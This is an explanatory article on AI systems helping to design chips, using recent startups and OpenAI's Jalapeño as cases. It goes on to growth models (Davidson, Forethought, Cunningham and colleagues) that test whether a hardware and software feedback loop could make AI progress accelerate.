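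If the method works for manufactured chips, though, it could save far more time than automatic placement. According to industry experts cited in the Huxiu article, hardware code and functional verification can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year design cycle for a complex chip. Reducing those months to two weeks would cut the cycle to between 10.5 and 12.5 months, if nothing else changed. This estimate is generous because it assumes that agents can handle a complex chip as easily as Redwood and that nobody has to check their work. Architect Labs says it expects AI-generated designs to reach tape-out later in 2026, which would be a much better test of the method.

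### Ricursive Intelligence, Cognichip and access to real designs

Investors have put more money into Ricursive Intelligence, the company founded by AlphaChip's creators, than into companies with more results. It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Huxiu. Architect Labs had raised $24 million by June, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. Investors in such companies hope to automate the whole design process. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital took AlphaChip as evidence that AI could do this, and asked what would happen if designing a chip took days instead of two to three years.

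Huxiu groups Ricursive with Architect Labs and Cognichip, another startup that wants to rebuild chip development around AI and supply finished designs. Neither Ricursive nor Cognichip appears to have announced a manufactured chip that its system designed, or a development time that outsiders could check. Their funding reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence that chips are being designed faster.

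The startups may struggle to get enough training examples. Companies keep most serious chip designs, and the records of what went wrong with them, secret. They may see a startup that designs chips as a competitor and refuse to share. Nvidia has an advantage because it can train models on its own past designs. OpenAI took a different approach in September 2026, when it agreed with Synopsys to develop a model that can operate Synopsys's design software.

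Adoption may also be slow. Huxiu describes a typical trial in which a chip company gives an agent to fewer than ten engineers and watches the results for a year to 18 months before deciding whether to expand. This caution is reasonable because one missed bug can set a company back months and cost it tens of millions of dollars.

### When a chip helps to design its successor

The feedback loop that interests forecasters requires an AI system to help design the chips that its successors will train or run on, and those chips have to make the successors better or more numerous chip designers. An agent could design excellent chips for washing machines without speeding up its own improvement. VerCore doesn't meet the requirement either, since nobody would run a leading language model on it.

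Jalapeño comes much closer to completing the loop. OpenAI's models helped to design it, and early samples have already run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, one of the company's coding models. But according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), Jalapeño isn't designed for training models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others, while Google has TPUs for both training and inference. Google's loop is therefore more complete, even though AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve have done only a small part of the design work.

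Jalapeño would affect later chips mainly by making AI cheaper to run. OpenAI reports that it does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's previous generation of systems, so the company could run up to 1.9 times as many agents on the same supply of electricity. That would speed up the next chip only if the designers were short of agents. Hundreds of agents probably use a tiny share of OpenAI's total computing power, so the company could run more on its existing chips if it expected them to help. The designers are more likely to be waiting for design software, human decisions or the factory.

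Architect Labs says that Alibaba's AI model Qwen ran on the Redwood chip and helped design the chip's next version. The company calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement, but gives no measure of how much Qwen contributed. Qwen could have given the same help running on an ordinary Nvidia chip, so the experiment doesn't show that Redwood made the next design better or faster.

OpenAI's later chips could provide better evidence. In August 2026, the company said its second generation was "deep in development", months before it planned to deploy the first, Jalapeño. Agents running on Jalapeño therefore can't have done much of that design work. The third generation was only starting to take shape, so it may be the first that such agents could help design from the beginning.

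## Growth models of the hardware loop

To predict what would happen if chips and the AI systems that run on them kept improving each other, forecasters often start from the history of computing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), for example, describes a feedback loop that predates today's AI, in which better chips power better chip design tools. Turning that history into a prediction requires a model of how much research each improvement takes and how much of that research computers do.

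### People, computers and the growth of hardware

Let A be the level of hardware, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Let L be the amount of human research each year and C the computing power that the researchers use. A simple model combines them into one yearly research input R:

R = L^(1−a) C^a

The exponent *a* is the same measure of loop strength as in the 2008 debate. If *a* is 0.1, doubling computing power raises research input by 7 percent, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 87 percent.

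Research accumulates. If S is the total research input to date, then in suitable units

A = S^r

where r is the returns to research. If r is 3, each doubling of S doubles the level of hardware three times.

Now suppose human research grows at a rate n and hardware at a rate g. Suppose also that the researchers' computing power grows in step with hardware, so C grows at g too. This is roughly what happened at Intel, where demand for chip-design computing grew 34 percent a year, compared with 41 percent for anything that doubles every two years. Research input then grows at (1 − a)n + ag. When growth is steady, the total S grows at the same rate as the yearly input, and hardware grows r times as fast:

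g = r[(1 − a)n + ag]

Collecting the terms in g gives

g = r(1 − a)n / (1 − ar)

Better computers contribute *r* × *ag* of this growth, a share *ar* of the total. If the researchers' computers stopped improving, hardware growth would eventually fall by that share. The rest comes from growth in human research.

This formula holds only if *ar* is less than 1. To see what happens otherwise, keep the number of researchers constant. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

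A^a / S = S^(ar − 1)

If *ar* is less than 1, this rate falls as research accumulates, so progress slows unless companies keep adding researchers. If *ar* is more than 1, the rate rises and each doubling of hardware takes less time than the one before.

A sudden speed-up doesn't have to lead to acceleration. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and AI agents suddenly did the work of nine extra researchers for each human researcher. Hardware would at first improve about eight times as fast, but if *ar* stayed below 1, the pace would gradually return to its old level.

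### What Moore's law implies for the loop

Data on the research effort behind Moore's law can illustrate the formula. Bloom and colleagues estimated that this effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, between 1971 and 2014. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times, or about 5.2 times for each doubling of research effort.

It would be a mistake to conclude that r is 5.2, because the ratio already includes whatever help the researchers got from better computers. Setting g/n to 5.2 in the growth formula and solving for r gives

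r = 5.2 / (1 − a + 5.2a)

If *a* is 0.1, r is about 3.7 and the loop supplied about 37 percent of growth. Without better computers for the researchers, transistor counts would have doubled about every three years instead of every two. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *a*. None of these values is an estimate.

| Past loop strength *a* | Returns to research r | Share of growth from the loop | Value of *a* needed for acceleration |
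|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 37% | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 69% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 84% | 0.60 |

A loop can therefore supply most hardware growth without making that growth accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point about AI research. It compares the strength of feedback with the rising difficulty of research using a single "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

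The last column shows why forecasters care so much about automation. In every row, *a* has to rise by about a fifth of the distance between its past value and 1, which means computers would have to take over about a fifth of the weight that the formula still gives to people. Hardware progress could then accelerate without research becoming more productive, as long as r didn't fall.

### Why loop strength is so uncertain

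One possible way to estimate *a* is from a company's budget. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain that if a company divides its research money as efficiently as possible, each input's share of spending equals its exponent in a formula like this one. A chip maker that did so and spent $5 of every $100 of its research money on computing would have an *a* of 0.05. If its managers misjudged how useful computing was, the share would reflect only their estimate.

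An accurate figure for one chip maker would still leave out its suppliers' computers, and it would describe only the present. AI agents that write and check hardware code could raise *a* well above the value that fit earlier design tools.

The shape of the formula matters too. It assumes that more computing can always make up for a shortage of people. Suppose instead that some of the work has to wait for people and the rest has to wait for computers, as in the earlier formula for development time. Measuring L and C relative to their present levels, research input would be

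R = 1 / [(1 − a)/L + a/C]

The two formulas give very different results, even when *a* is 0.1 in both and the number of researchers stays the same.

| Change to the researchers' computers | Research input, first formula | Research input, second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times slower | 37% lower | 91% lower |
| 100 times faster | 58% higher | 11% higher |
| Infinitely fast | No limit | 11% higher |

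With the second formula, better computers help less and less as the remaining human work comes to dominate. The loop's share of growth shrinks towards zero, and hardware progress can't accelerate however high r is. Avoiding this requires moving more kinds of work from people to computers, as synthesis and placement programs did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how well computing can replace people in AI research. A similar measurement for chip design would show which formula is more accurate.

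*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a related objection to models that simply count AI researchers: they imply, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work AI does per unit of computing. A faster chip mainly improves the second. If no AI agent can settle a processor's architecture, running a thousand times as many agents won't help much with that task.

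### Davidson's model and the three loops

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, published *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, which presented one of the first formal models of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, more computing power for training lets AI do a larger share of human work, including research on hardware and software. That research makes more computing power available.

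Davidson built the model before AI agents could design even a small processor, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Its estimate of the returns to hardware research is still in use: each doubling of research inputs had led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The ratio for transistor counts, a different measure, is similar at 5.2.

Davidson later developed these ideas at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the feedback into three loops. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

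| Loop | Main delay | Rough chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion-fold or more |
| Chip technology | Months to change the factories, then many months to make enough chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold using energy collected on Earth |

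The paper stresses that all these numbers are very rough. The probabilities are conditional on AI having already taken over all the relevant work, and they don't account for regulation or conflict, so they are not forecasts that hardware progress will accelerate by any particular date.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software loop first, because AI companies own the data on their work and can test new software without manufacturing anything. Much of the knowledge in chip companies passes from experienced researchers to their apprentices, so it is harder to collect for training an AI. Robots that can do every job in a chip factory would probably come last.

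The loops can reinforce one another. In the paper's simplest treatment, their strengths add up, so two loops with strengths of 0.6 each would together exceed the threshold of 1. This is why the paper gives a 75 percent chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and a 90 percent chance that all three loops together would.

They describe several ways this could happen. In the most gradual scenario, the first two loops are too weak, and progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace, then accelerates as robots build more factories. In the fastest, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI then finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips.

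### From five doublings to four

The argument that chip technology would accelerate depends on a few adjustments to Davidson's earlier estimate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) present these adjustments in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they call a rough research note.

| Step | Reason | Doublings of output per doubling of input |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Past returns to all hardware research inputs | 5 |
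| Count only thinking work | Assume that it makes up 60 percent of the inputs | 3 |
| Include better AI | Better chips run more AI researchers and also train more capable ones | 6 |
| Allow for harder research | The easiest improvements have gone | 4 |

They then lower the figure again because experts expect the current kind of chip to reach its physical limits, but still think it is comfortably above 1. In the growth formula, the second row corresponds to *a* = 0.6, because AI would do all the thinking but none of the physical work. The resulting 3 is the product *ar*, which must exceed 1 for acceleration.

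Davidson's starting estimate of r may be too high. If, like the ratio of 5.2, it counts gains from better computers as gains from research, the true r is lower. In the illustration above, a past loop strength of 0.1 reduces r to 3.7, and the second row would then be 2.2. A past strength of 0.5 would reduce the second row to 1.0, which is the threshold, and the later adjustments would raise it to about 1.3. The conclusion could still hold after this correction, but by a much smaller margin.

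The figure of 60 percent is also an assumption. If thinking made up only a fifth of the inputs, the value in the second row would be 1 even with the original estimate. The doubling in the third row describes AI researchers that don't yet exist, so the history of chips can't confirm it. The paper's own odds of 65 percent are far lower than a reliable estimate of 4 would justify, which suggests that the paper also treats the estimate as seriously doubtful.

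*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces this kind of step-by-step estimate with a general model of several research sectors, in which advances in one sector help the others. It also includes an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

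This result shows how little automation outside software the model needs, because the sectors and the economy add to one another's growth. It is weaker evidence about the real world because the simulation, though calibrated to recent trends in AI, assumes that software research is fully automated.

The economic loop also complicates the history of chips. Chip makers could afford 18 times as much research partly because better chips sold so well. The simple formula treats that growth in research as an outside input, so it leaves out one way better hardware pays for its own improvement.

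### Physical experiments

The most direct objection to these models is that hardware researchers have to build and test things, as the decades of work on extreme ultraviolet lithography showed. A million AI researchers could plan more experiments than any factory could run.

The step from 5 to 3 in Forethought's estimate is meant to allow for this, but it gives physical work a fixed weight of 40 percent and assumes that more thinking can always replace some of it. That is a reasonable approximation if researchers can choose better experiments or learn more from each one. If every advance needs a minimum number of wafers, the second formula above fits better, and extra thinking soon stops helping.

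Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI automates the remaining tasks fast enough. This is a good answer for tasks that software can take over, such as writing tests for a chip. For physical experiments, the disagreement mostly becomes one about the speed of automation, because robots would have to take over the laboratories too.

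Davidson and colleagues also argue that the slowest kinds of research drive only a small part of hardware progress. They think chip design and ASML's work on lithography matter more than basic materials science. The case is stronger for design than for lithography. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but ASML has to build new machines and factories have to install them before anyone can use an improvement in lithography. Much of the growth in transistor counts has depended on these slower improvements.

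Research also can't all happen at once. In the formula for S, a hundred people working for ten years contribute as much as a thousand people working for one. But the thousand have less time to wait for one another's results, and many will try the same idea. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test for an explosion, which is whether technology has grown faster than the research that produced it. As the title indicates, limits on working in parallel could delay an explosion that this test predicts.

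Past estimates of r already include some of this loss, since the number of chip researchers grew 18-fold. But that growth took 43 years, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if AI increased the number of researchers a hundredfold in one year. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a sceptical essay on AI research, predicts that waste and repetition will increase as companies add more computing power and agents, and that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve.

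### Factory delays and the time between generations

Researchers have to wait for factories to make better hardware before they can use it, but the growth formula assumes they can use it as soon as they invent it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many AI chips as the world already has would take about a year. They based their estimate on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months.

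*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a later Forethought paper, examines how such delays affect growth. It begins with models in which the rate of improvement depends only on the current level A:

dA/dt = f(A)

Each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to go from a starting level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) is A², the integral equals 1/A₀, so A becomes infinite on a definite date, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 derivation. If f(A) is A log A, the integral is infinite, so A never becomes infinite, even though it grows faster than any exponential.

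The paper then considers the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose each hardware generation always takes three years, but the first doubles performance, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and so on. After 15 years, performance would be about 33,000 times as high, compared with 32 times for a steady doubling in each generation. Growth would keep accelerating, but performance would never become infinite.

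Generation time matters especially for hardware because major processors still take around four or five years to develop. If *ar* rose slightly above 1 today, the acceleration could take a decade or more to become obvious.

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought expect AI to shorten these delays. They argue that the quickest parts of the process will improve first, and that the resulting AI will then find faster ways to do the slow parts, including building factories. As evidence that very fast production is possible, they point out that fruit flies, each with a working brain, can double their population in days. They admit that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs and that a general-purpose chip might take longer to make.

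The fly shows that known physics allows rapid production of something that computes, but not how to reach that speed from a factory that needs thousands of processing steps. The same paper calls it very unlikely that AI could go from human level to far beyond it within days, since training a new model alone takes about three months.

### Diminishing returns and physical limits

Even a loop that starts to accelerate will eventually level off. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is true of any accelerating technology, and use human population as an example. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people produced more ideas for growing food, which supported still more people. Population growth has slowed since.

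How much this matters for hardware depends on how much further hardware can improve. One estimate is that the current kind of chip could improve about a hundredfold, and chip technology as a whole about a million-fold. The larger figure comes from Landauer's limit, a physical minimum for the energy that ordinary computation uses. At the pace of Moore's law, the first improvement would take about 13 years and the second about 40.

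The modellers therefore respond to diminishing returns by saying that they have already lowered their estimate to allow for them, and that a lot can happen before chips get close to the limits. The first point is less convincing than the second, because the reduction from 6 to 4 is a judgement and returns could fall below 1 long before chips reach Landauer's limit. Engineers would probably need a different kind of technology to go beyond the first hundredfold improvement, and the past returns to shrinking ordinary transistors are a poor guide to how hard it would be to develop.

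### How close AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether the software loop is accelerating now. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if outside inputs such as human researchers and training computers stopped growing, and they call this self-sustaining acceleration. AI that can do all the research wouldn't guarantee it, as I. J. Good assumed in 1965 that it would, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last.

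Their condition multiplies three effects:

(returns to research) × (effect of better AI on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

For the first, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so the result is about 1, much lower than Davidson's estimate of 5 for hardware. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI model's scores on many tests. They estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by 6.5 points.

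The second effect then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15 percent more productive.

The best evidence suggests a smaller gain. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points on the index since early 2025. If AI gave no help at the start, this works out at

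4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, since the engineers were judging their own productivity. Doing individual tasks faster also speeds up only part of research. They conclude that the loop is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

Productivity could have grown faster recently than the average over 16 points shows. If it had doubled over just the last four points, the gain would have been 19 percent per point, above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so a recent increase in productivity is plausible. But a company can use far more computing without getting proportionally more research from it.

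Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They mainly ask for better data from AI companies, including how much each spends on researchers, experiments and AI that does research.

The calculation also holds the computers used to train AI fixed, so it leaves out gains from better chips. Adding the hardware loop would bring the total closer to the threshold, but more slowly, because chips take time to manufacture. Cunningham and colleagues list a combined model of software, hardware and data among their next steps.
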